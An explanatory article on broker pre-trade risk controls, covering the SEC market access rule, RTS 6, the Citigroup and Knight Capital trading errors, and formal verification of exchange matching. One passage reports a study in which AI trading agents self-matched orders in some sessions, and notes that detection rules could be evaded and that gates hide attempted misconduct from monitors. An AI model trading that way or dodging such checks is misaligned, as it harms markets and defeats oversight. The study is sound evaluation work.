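Some brokers used to let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking the orders first. The SEC ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The rule also covers brokers' own trading, including market makers' quotes. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished for breaking it.

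Some firms argued that exchanges should run the checks, since an exchange would treat all its users' orders alike. The SEC let brokers use tools provided by exchanges but kept the brokers responsible for the checks. This makes sense for credit limits, because an exchange may know little about a customer's orders elsewhere, just as NYMEX knew little about Amaranth's swaps on ICE. In Europe, trading venues must also run their own price and size checks under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, so an order there has to pass two sets of checks.

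According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker's "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks means that it must be able to monitor them directly, and that nobody else, including the customer, may adjust them during trading. The broker may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and the broker must verify this rather than rely on assurances. The broker may also install the checks on the customer's premises, provided it keeps making sure that the customer cannot tamper with them.

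The staff also ruled out letting a broker send an order that breaches a limit and then cancel it immediately, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives.

The European counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price bands, maximum order values and sizes, and limits on message count, market risk and credit risk. It also requires a throttle on each trading algorithm, so that after a set number of repeated executions the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

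Neither rule sets specific limits. In the United States, a broker must be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit meaningfully restricts its exposure. It may raise the limit after a customer reaches it, but must record why. RTS 6 is stricter about blocked orders. A firm may let one through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires an American broker to review its checks at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply.

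### Counting orders that have not traded yet

When the SEC proposed the rule, one commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades towards a limit. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the first trade is reported back. RTS 6 also requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

The check for a position limit is a short algorithm. Let p be the trader's position, B the total quantity of her open buy orders, S the total quantity of her open sell orders, and L the limit.

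1. Accept an order to buy q only if p + B + q ≤ L, and then add q to B.
2. Accept an order to sell q only if p − S − q ≥ −L, and then add q to S.
3. When a quantity x of a buy order trades, add x to p and subtract it from B. When x of a sell order trades, subtract x from both p and S.
4. When the exchange confirms a cancellation, subtract the untraded quantity from B or S.

The coffee trader has a position of 100 tonnes and a limit of 150. Her first order to buy 40 tonnes raises B to 40. When she places a second order for 40, the check computes 100 + 40 + 40 = 180 and rejects the order because the total exceeds her limit.

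A check that ignored open orders would accept both. A program can make the error much larger. If it sends an order for 40 tonnes every millisecond, and confirmation of each trade takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, 50 orders will pass while the recorded position is still 100 tonnes. Those orders could take the real position to 2,100 tonnes, 14 times the limit.

The algorithm also leaves open sell orders, S, out of the test for buying, because the purchase may go through when the sale does not. Suppose the trader holds 100 tonnes, has an open order to sell 80, and now wants to buy 120. If only the purchase goes through, she will hold 220, so the algorithm tests 220 against the limit and refuses the order. Subtracting the open sale would give 100 − 80 + 120 = 140, and the order would be accepted. Step 4 waits for the exchange to confirm a cancellation because the order can still trade while the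 cancellation is on its way. When a buy order trades, quantity moves from B to p without changing their sum, which makes it possible to prove that the algorithm keeps the position within the limit.

This caution restricts market makers, who place many orders and expect few of them to trade. A market maker with a limit of 1,000 shares and no position might want to bid for 200 shares on each of ten exchanges, but the algorithm would accept only five of those orders. For credit and capital thresholds, the SEC lets brokers count open orders at a discount if a reasonable model shows that most will not trade. With a discount of 90%, the ten orders would count as 200 shares. If prices fell suddenly, however, all ten might trade at once and leave the market maker with 2,000 shares. Because the discount relies on an estimate, the limit is no longer guaranteed to hold, so the SEC expects brokers to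 keep checking the model's accuracy.

A broker has to be more cautious still if its checks on different exchanges do not share a running total. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million credit limit trades on five exchanges, and the broker sets a limit of $200,000 on each. Even if the customer leaves one limit unused, the broker cannot raise another. This keeps the customer within the $1 million total, but a customer who uses only one exchange can trade only a fifth of that amount.

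### Limits on one order and limits on the total

A maximum order size does not restrict the total, because a trader can split a large order into small ones. Often this is quite innocent. In May 2018, an exchange refused an order from Citigroup to buy 3,516,027 shares in one company, because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million for a single order. As the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) recounts, staff divided it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares and sent them again. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises the financial soundness of British banks.)

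Citigroup was moving a client's holding from another bank, so it needed to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. But only the first of the two orders arrived before the closing auction ended, and nobody had noticed that the exchange had refused the matching sale as well. The unmatched purchase, which had no price limit, pushed the price up. When the price fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million. It later changed its software to account for each exchange's maximum order size.

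*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated market to compare limits on single orders with limits on totals for AI trading agents. It distinguishes a gate, which can refuse an order before it reaches the market, from a detector, which looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. In its example, a gate refuses an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading quantity) but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price.

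The first gate rejects any order larger than twice the quantity that other traders usually offer at the best price. It also rejects any order that would trade against the agent's own orders or leave the agent with orders at more than two prices on one side of the market. The second gate adds a cap on the agent's total open orders on each side, also set at twice the usual quantity. If that quantity is 10 lots, the second gate accepts two of the six small orders and rejects the third. The simulator also limited the agent's worst-case position in every session, with or without these gates.

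Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions of 12 simulated minutes with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In some sessions the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply, and in others it acted as a market maker. The detectors checked for patterns associated with spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel, to move the price) and for self-matches, in which a trader is both buyer and seller.

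Every alert was for a self-match in market making. Without a gate, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions. There were no alerts with either gate.

The gates also stopped some legitimate trading. With the second gate, the quantity that Sonnet both bought and sold fell by about 15%. Of the 89 orders refused, 63 broke the rule about the number of prices, 16 would have been self-matches and 9 exceeded the cap on the total. Most of the refusals were therefore unrelated to the misconduct the detectors had found. A firm worried only about self-matches could probably prevent them while blocking less legitimate trading by using that check alone. The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without a detectable loss of trading, but Haiku traded less and showed no detectable benefit.

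The absence of alerts under the gates shows little about how the models behaved, because the gates refuse the self-matching orders that would trigger alerts. Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for large totals. If the gate caps an agent's open orders at m times the usual quantity and the detector raises an alert at k times that quantity, no alert can occur when m is less than k. In their tests m was 2 and k was 3, so with a usual quantity of 10 lots, the gate capped the total at 20 lots, while an alert required 30. To judge the agent, a firm would have to look at the orders that the gate refused, such as Sonnet's 16 attempted self-matches.

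The paper also found that strategies designed to avoid its detection rules could succeed, so even without a gate, an absence of alerts is weak evidence of good conduct. The results come from one simplified market and two models from one company, so the size of the costs may differ in real trading.

### Limits set too loosely

A firm can have every required check but set the limits so high that they stop almost nothing. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so one order could have been 63 times a normal day's trading. Some other trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which the firm cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times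 between late 2012 and mid-2014, and Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million.

Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of these limits, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. The firm's periodic reviews confirmed that the checks were working as expected, but nobody asked whether the limits were low enough to be useful. The firm had plenty of warning signs, having asked exchanges more than 200 times to treat its trades as clear errors, according to the ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016).

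In May 2013, a Merrill Lynch trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko less than a minute before trading closed. Fearing that part of the order was stuck, the trader entered another order for 150,000 shares and chose an aggressive algorithm. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, and the exchanges cancelled all trades at or below $87.56.

The first order was about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, which the market could probably have absorbed over several hours, so a lower size limit might not have been the right remedy. The problem was how quickly the shares were sold, and a check that refused sales far below the quoted price would have been a better safeguard. Some of Merrill Lynch's desks had failed to introduce such a check when the rule required it.

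### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The main gap in Citigroup's checks in 2022 was the lack of a limit on the total value of the orders. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British markets, describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024). On the morning of May 2, a trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the system prepared orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

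A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. One soft limit, set at $100 million, applied to the value of the whole basket, but a data feed was down, so the warning message could not include that value. The same fault affected the field the trader used to check the order, which showed minus 58 million, the figure the trader expected for a sale. A final window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

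| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Intended | $58 million |
| Entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits on single orders | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the final confirmation | $196 billion |
| Refused by the next system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Most of the remaining orders had not traded because the algorithm was spreading them over the day. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 a.m. and cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending them. Two monitoring teams had received alerts, but neither warned the trader. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid the two regulators fines totalling £61.6 million.

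The hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares applied to each company's shares separately, so a basket of 349 companies could have reached $698 billion without breaching the dollar limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have stopped every order.

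London had another check that would have worked, but it applied only to orders sent straight to an exchange, which could not exceed 95% of a share's average daily volume. These orders went through the bank's own algorithms, where there was no such hard limit. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, since a test that followed orders through all of them could have revealed such gaps. Within two weeks, the bank had added both missing limits in London and cut the dollar limit on each company's shares to $250 million.

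### What regulators found in 2025

The shock to Nordic share prices that morning led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to examine firms' pre-trade checks in 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported that most firms had built the checks into their trading, but that ESMA found their implementation and governance "often divergent and not always robust". In February 2026, ESMA issued guidance for national regulators, which Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes as more detailed than RTS 6 but not binding.

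In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were in management. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for each check, and some compliance staff did not understand the checks well.

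A good check can become less effective when nobody has to keep it up to date, as happened at Citigroup. One of its systems suspended trading in a share if the price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error of May 2022. During the sell-off, the check suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the incident.

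## The Knight Capital loss of 2012

Knight Capital's error arose in the last program before the exchange, after most of the firm's checks, whereas Citigroup's mistake entered at the start of the orders' path, so several later checks had a chance to catch it. Knight was a New Jersey brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes the events of August 1, 2012. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

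### Old code on one server

The program was a router called SMARS. It received a customer's order, the parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had traded the full amount. SMARS once used a function called Power Peg, which was turned on by a flag in the order. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which could now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

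In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors starting August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag. Knight installed it in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to. The flag now turned on the new code on seven servers but still turned on Power Peg on the eighth.

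When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began trading without a stopping point. To fill a customer's order for 500 shares, a correct server might buy 100 shares five times and stop, but the faulty one would keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight eventually lost over $460 million on these positions.

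### Why the existing controls did not act

Knight checked for erroneous orders when customers submitted them, again in its order management system, and again in the system that filled some orders internally. None of these checks could catch the problem, because the 212 customer orders were normal. The error arose later, when the router split them up, and Knight had no adequate check on what the router sent out. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the excess without anyone choosing a limit. A maximum order size might not have helped even if Knight had applied it to the router's output, since the average trade was only about 100 shares.

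A price check on the router's orders kept each parent order's price limit, and therefore those of its child orders, within 9.5% of the best price quoted when the parent order arrived. But the check did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of unwanted trades at prices within that range.

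Some trading groups had position limits, but unlike the position-check algorithm, these limits did not count outstanding orders. A larger problem was that Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders, although the market access rule required one.

The unwanted trades accumulated in the "33 Account", which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The account had a gross position limit of $2 million, but exceeding it had no effect because Knight had not linked the account to any control that could stop orders. Knight did have such controls in one trading group, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

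Knight relied on staff to watch PMON, a monitor that showed positions after trades were made. Senior staff noticed the large positions in the 33 Account when the market opened. However, PMON did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already, and it sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

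At about 8:01 a.m., Knight's router began processing a separate group of orders for trading before the open, and an internal system started emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The emails named the function at fault, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open.

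Finally, Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The staff tried to find the fault while the router continued to trade.

### Why removing the new code made things worse

The staff suspected the software they had just installed, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old meaning of the flag on those servers, and customers' orders that arrived with the flag set now turned on Power Peg there too. The SEC does not give the time of this change or say how much of the loss resulted from it.

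*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), published on the software operations blog Kitchen Soap, criticizes the order. It points out that returning to the last working version is an unsurprising response to trouble after an update. The old version was safe only if no trading order carried the flag, so Knight would also have had to stop sending flagged orders to the router. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading without anyone having to understand the fault.

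### What an automatic block could have prevented

Knight's final gross position was $3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion, or $6.65 billion. That is about 3,300 times the $2 million limit on the 33 Account. If the position had grown at a steady pace for 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, the account would have reached its limit in

2,700 × $2 million ÷ $6,650 million ≈ 0.8 seconds

An automatic block on the router's orders at that point could have prevented almost all of the accumulation. The table compares this with slower or looser controls. It assumes that the loss would have been about 7% of the gross position, as it was in reality.

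| Control | Trading stops after | Gross position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| Block at $2 million, acting a minute late | 61 seconds | $150 million | $10 million |
| Block at $200 million | 81 seconds | $200 million | $14 million |
| Staff disconnect the router after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

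Knight did not trade at a steady pace. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, with the largest excess at 9:58. This suggests that Knight's position grew more slowly at first. But the data firm Nanex, quoted in Martens (2012), found several stocks with more than 100 trades a second from the open, while Knight averaged about ten a second per stock over the whole period. The pace affects when a prompt block at $2 million would act, but not the size of the position at that point. It matters more for the delayed controls. If the start was slow, a shutdown after five minutes would have cost less than the table shows.

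The calculation also assumes that the account started empty and that all the unwanted trades reached it promptly. In fact the account also held other positions, so it may have been closer to its limit, and a block might have acted even sooner. But ordinary business might sometimes have triggered the block too, stopping customers' orders needlessly and tempting Knight to raise the limit. Even a limit 100 times higher would have prevented about 97% of the accumulation, so the case for a block does not depend on setting the limit exactly right.

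The limit would have to apply to gross positions. Knight's long and short positions largely offset each other, leaving a net position of only about $350 million, so a limit on net positions could have allowed a much larger build-up.

### Narrow reviews and a defective certificate

Knight had reviewed its controls when the market access rule took effect in 2011, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

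Knight had another chance to find these gaps that October, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to generate quotes on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but the SEC criticised the firm for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from recurring. Knight did not consider whether another system could send bad orders for a different reason. A general limit on the firm's exposure would have covered unforeseen faults.

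In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the market access rule requires, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the controls themselves. He would presumably have signed a correctly worded certificate too, so better wording alone would have changed little. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, and they also believed that Knight complied.

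Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

### How the firm survived

Knight could not undo most of the trades. According to The Trade, the New York Stock Exchange's parent company reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount, as Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives a later figure of $457.6 million for the trading loss, or $461.1 million with related costs.

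Knight Capital's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2012), shows about $1.5 billion of shareholders' equity and $365 million of cash at the end of June. The loss was less than a third of the firm's equity but more than its cash. A broker needs the confidence of its customers and trading partners, and some of Knight's customers had stopped sending it orders. In a filing that Mondo Visione quoted, Knight wrote that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue.

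On August 6, investors put $400 million into Knight in exchange for preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares. The terms were so generous to them that Knight recorded a $373.4 million non-cash dividend to reflect the benefit (Knight Capital, 2012). In July 2013 Knight combined with Getco, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings, which Virtu Financial acquired in 2017.

### What popular accounts add

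Knight had $9.2 billion in assets and did not go bankrupt, but *Knightmare* (Seven, 2014), a widely shared retelling for software engineers, describes a company with nearly $400 million in assets that went bankrupt in 45 minutes. Knight built up its positions in 45 minutes, but its final loss also depended on the prices at which it later closed them. Dividing the loss by 45 to get about $10 million a minute is misleading if it suggests that Knight had lost all the money by 10:15. The number of orders is often reported inexactly too. The SEC's settlement order gives 4 million as the number of trades and refers only to "millions" of orders, but the agency's press release mentions more than 4 million orders.

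Seven also states that Knight had no kill switch. The SEC made the narrower finding that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it misbehaved, and its order does not say who finally stopped the trading. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a press report that the New York Stock Exchange called Knight at about 9:35, and several more times before deciding to shut it off. *The Knight Capital Disaster* instead says the firm's kill switch went off at 10:15.

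That account relies on second- or third-hand information from insiders. It attributes the missed server to an installation script that failed to connect to one machine but still reported success. This is plausible and would explain why nobody noticed, but the SEC's order does not mention a script. The account also gives ten servers instead of eight and a total of $7.65 billion instead of $6.65 billion, so its other details may also be unreliable.

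Another popular explanation, that the program kept buying high and selling low, cannot account for most of the loss. In an analysis of trading in one stock, quoted by NexusFi, Nanex concluded that Knight was losing about 15 cents on every pair of trades. The SEC's order does not describe this pattern. Even if Knight had bought half of the 397 million shares and sold the other half for 15 cents less per share, it would have lost only about $30 million. The rest must have had another source, such as the cost of getting out of the positions.

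Kitchen Soap has a more basic objection to using the order as an explanation. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with its rules, so the order lists what people failed to do and rarely explains why their actions made sense to them. For example, it does not explain why the technician thought all eight servers had the new code, or whether staff had learned to ignore the error emails because they came so often. The blog also argues that it is easy to call any control unreasonable after an accident. This argument has some merit because, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes, the SEC had not issued formal guidance on the rule, so firms had less help judging what was reasonable.

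The objection is weaker when applied to the missing automatic block. As a commenter on the blog replied, the SEC had called for independent checks at the point of market access years before the accident. A firm could have installed these checks without foreseeing a reused flag or a missed server. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, use Knight as an example of the risks in automated markets, where closely linked systems can leave people too little time to intervene. Better investigation might have made another installation error less likely, but a block on the router's output would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

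## Formal verification of exchange rules and risk checks

Knight Capital reviewed its controls by confirming that they worked as intended, and Citigroup tested its systems one at a time. Reviews and tests cover only the cases that somebody thinks to try, but formal verification can cover every case. A researcher writes a specification, which states a property in mathematical language, and proves that a program always has that property. A computer then checks each step of the proof. Researchers have done this for the rules exchanges use to match buyers with sellers. The same method can show that a position check keeps a trader within her limit whatever orders she sends.

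### Specifying how an exchange matches orders

For much of the trading day, stock exchanges run a continuous double auction. Each order states a quantity and either the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest price the seller will accept. When an order arrives, the exchange immediately trades it against any compatible orders already waiting, and any unfilled part waits for later orders.

Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, specified this process with three properties:

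- No tradable orders left resting: once the exchange has processed an order, every waiting buy order has a lower price than every waiting sell order.
- Price-time priority: if a waiting order trades, every order on its side with a better price, or with the same price and an earlier arrival, trades in full.
- Conservation: the exchange does not lose, invent or alter orders. If 60 shares of a 100-share order trade, the other 40 keep waiting at the same price and with the original arrival time.

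Suppose three people are each waiting to sell 100 shares. Ann asks $10.00, Bob also asks $10.00 but arrived later, and Carol asks $10.02. A buyer then bids $10.01 for 150 shares. The exchange should sell all of Ann's shares, 50 of Bob's and none of Carol's. If it sold only Ann's, the buyer's bid for the other 50 shares at $10.01 would stay open alongside Bob's offer at $10.00, although the two could trade. If it sold 100 of Bob's shares and 50 of Ann's, it would violate price-time priority. If it sold 50 of Bob's shares and still showed him offering 100, it would violate conservation.

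This example has only one correct outcome, and Garg and Sarswat proved that the same holds for every valid sequence of orders. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an exchange trades less of a new order than it could. Part of the new order is then left over, and so is part of a waiting order that could have traded with it. Conservation keeps both at their old prices, so two tradable orders are left resting. An exchange with all three properties must therefore trade as much as possible.
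2. Suppose two such exchanges trade the same total, but one sells more of Ann's shares and the other more of Bob's. If Ann has priority, the exchange that sold more of Bob's shares traded his order without completing hers. If Bob has priority, the other exchange made the same mistake. The two exchanges must therefore sell the same quantity for each person.
3. Both exchanges start the day with no waiting orders. Because they agree after each instruction, they begin the next one in the same state, and so they agree all day.

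Garg and Sarswat also proved that an ordinary matching algorithm has all three properties, so the properties do not contradict each other. They wrote the proofs in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, using about 6,000 lines of new code. Coq can translate a verified algorithm into the programming language OCaml, which is called program extraction. Anyone who runs the extracted program still has to trust Coq, the translation and the OCaml compiler, but not a programmer's hand-written version of the algorithm.

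### Auditing an exchange from its records

Because the correct outcome is unique, a regulator can audit an exchange without seeing its code. The regulator runs the verified program on the day's orders and compares the resulting trades with those the exchange recorded. A difference means the exchange broke one of the three properties or its records are wrong. If several outcomes were correct, a difference might mean only that the exchange had chosen a different correct outcome.

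A match shows that the exchange handled that day's orders correctly, not that it always will. The comparison also covers only who traded with whom and in what quantity. Garg and Sarswat left trade prices out of their model, so their checker would not detect a trade at the wrong price.

The checker processed records for two real stocks, about 31,000 instructions in total, in under a second. It found no problems in one stock's records. In the other's, it reported a mismatch, which was traced to a cancellation that the exchange had recorded before the order it cancelled.

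Real exchanges accept more kinds of instruction than buy, sell and cancel, so Garg and Sarswat first translated the others into these three. A market order to buy becomes a buy order at the highest price the computer can represent. An order that must trade immediately or not at all becomes an order followed by a cancellation of whatever is left. Iceberg orders, which display only part of their quantity, fit this scheme poorly because their priority depends on more than price and time.

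In *Double Auctions*, Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) verified call auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a fixed period and then trades them all at one price. Their work extended *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2020), which dealt mainly with orders for a single unit. The rules of a call auction determine how much of each order trades but not who trades with whom. If one buyer wants one unit and another wants two, and two sellers offer the same quantities, the exchange can pair them in more than one way. The checker therefore compares the total quantity that each order traded.

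Garg and colleagues ran the checker on one day's records for the 100 largest stocks on an exchange they do not name, and it flagged three stocks. In each case the exchange had left a market order to sell unmatched, although it had matched market orders to buy. These were the only market sell orders in the data. For each one, the records also contained an update that matched the auction price exactly and the auction time to the microsecond. A trader could hardly have arranged that, so Garg and colleagues suspect that the exchange's own system created the updates, perhaps under a rule they did not know about. When they removed the market sell orders from the input, the checker found no violations. The checker had detected a real departure from the specification, but it could not determine whether the exchange or the specification was at fault.

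The 2022 checker for continuous auctions was too slow for heavily traded products, taking 4 hours and 20 minutes to process two million randomly generated orders. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, replaced its lists of waiting orders with search trees, which cut the time to 20 seconds. The new program processed ten million orders in 1 minute and 47 seconds. They proved that it always produces the same trades as the old one, rather than proving the three properties again.

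This took Garg and Sarswat more work than they expected, because the theorems about trees in Coq's standard library were weaker than they needed. The theorem about adding an order to a tree covered the order's identifying number, but not the price and quantity stored with it. The library's proofs were correct, but Garg and Sarswat had to prove stronger statements before they could rely on it.

### Looking for flaws in the rules of a UBS trading venue

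A log checker finds errors after the trades have happened, but an exchange that writes its rules in a formal language can look for flaws before it opens. Garg and colleagues credit *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) with showing why this matters and identifying open problems. Passmore and Ignatovich also sell a tool for this, Imandra, which tries to prove a property and produces a counterexample if it is false.

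They had demonstrated it on a dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display orders, run by the Swiss bank UBS. In January 2015 UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million to settle charges that included failing to tell all its customers about one type of order (SEC, 2015). In *2015 SEC Fine Against UBS ATS*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) translated UBS's public description of the dark pool into about 800 lines of code and used Imandra to check whether its ranking of orders was consistent, meaning that if order A ranks above B, and B above C, then A ranks above C.

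Imandra found three orders at the same price for which this fails. Order 1 is a firm order that arrived at time 237. Order 2 is a conditional indication, which a trader has to confirm before it can trade, and it also arrived at 237. Order 3 is a smaller conditional indication that arrived at 236. By the published rules, as Ignatovich and Passmore read them:

- Order 1 ranks above order 2, because firm orders win when price and time are equal.
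- Order 2 ranks above order 3, because size counts before time between two conditional indications.
- Order 3 ranks above order 1, because it arrived earlier.

A program that sorted orders by these rules might produce a different queue depending on which pair it compared first.

*Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) reports that the study won first place among 620 companies in a competition run by UBS. The study found the flaw in an interpretation of a document, without access to UBS's code, so the dark pool itself may have worked differently. The document describes the size rule as the order in which UBS invites traders to confirm their indications. If UBS kept that list separate from its ranking of firm orders, the contradiction disappears.

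Imandra's published model also departs slightly from UBS's rules. It treats two conditional indications of equal size as tied, while the rules would rank the earlier one first. This does not affect the counterexample, but it shows that a formal model can contain mistakes.

Imandra can also look for undisclosed rules, which were part of the SEC's case. Ignatovich and Passmore compare two situations that are identical in every restriction UBS had disclosed. If the best buy and sell orders trade in one situation but not in the other, something undisclosed must be causing the difference. But not every counterexample reveals a defect. When they tested whether the more aggressive of two otherwise similar orders always trades first, the exception they found was an option clients could choose.

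### Proving that a position check works

The position check described earlier is simple enough that we can prove by hand that it always keeps a trader's position p between −L and L, where L is her limit. The check accepts an order only if p would stay in that range even if the order and all her open orders on the same side traded in full. Her open buy orders total B and her open sell orders total S.

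Because open orders can take a trader over a limit that she is still within, the proof needs a statement that includes them:

p + B ≤ L and p − S ≥ −L

This is an invariant, meaning it is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. It is true at the start if the trader's position is within the limit and she has no open orders. The table shows how each later event affects the two sums.

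| Event | p + B | p − S |
|---|---|---|
| The check accepts an order to buy q | Rises by q, to at most L | No change |
| The check accepts an order to sell q | No change | Falls by q, to at least −L |
| A quantity x of a buy order trades | No change | Rises by x |
| A quantity x of a sell order trades | Falls by x | No change |
| The exchange confirms that it cancelled a buy order | Falls | No change |
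| The exchange confirms that it cancelled a sell order | No change | Rises |

Only accepting a buy order can raise p + B, and only accepting a sell order can lower p − S. The check rejects any order that would take either value past the limit, so the invariant holds after every event. Because B and S are never negative, −L ≤ p − S ≤ p ≤ p + B ≤ L, so the position never leaves the range from −L to L.

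The proof depends on several assumptions about what happens outside the algorithm. Every order has to go through the check, which the orders from Knight's router did not. The check must also finish recording one order before it tests the next. Otherwise, two orders could both be approved against the same unused capacity, as happened with the shared budget in Khan's experiments.

The exchange must report every trade. A late report does no harm, because the firm keeps counting the order in B until the report arrives, but a lost report can make the firm underestimate what a trader holds. Suppose the coffee trader holds 100 tonnes and orders 40 more. She buys 25 of them, but the report is lost, and she cancels the remaining 15. If the firm removes all 40 tonnes from B when the exchange confirms the cancellation, it will think she holds 100 tonnes when she holds 125. The firm must also keep counting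 a cancelled order in B until the exchange confirms the cancellation.

The position must also change only through the events in the table. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades that have already happened, as they did after Merrill Lynch's sale of Anadarko shares. If the coffee trader holds 150 tonnes, sells 50 and buys 50 back, she is at her limit of 150. If the exchange then cancels the sale, she holds 200.

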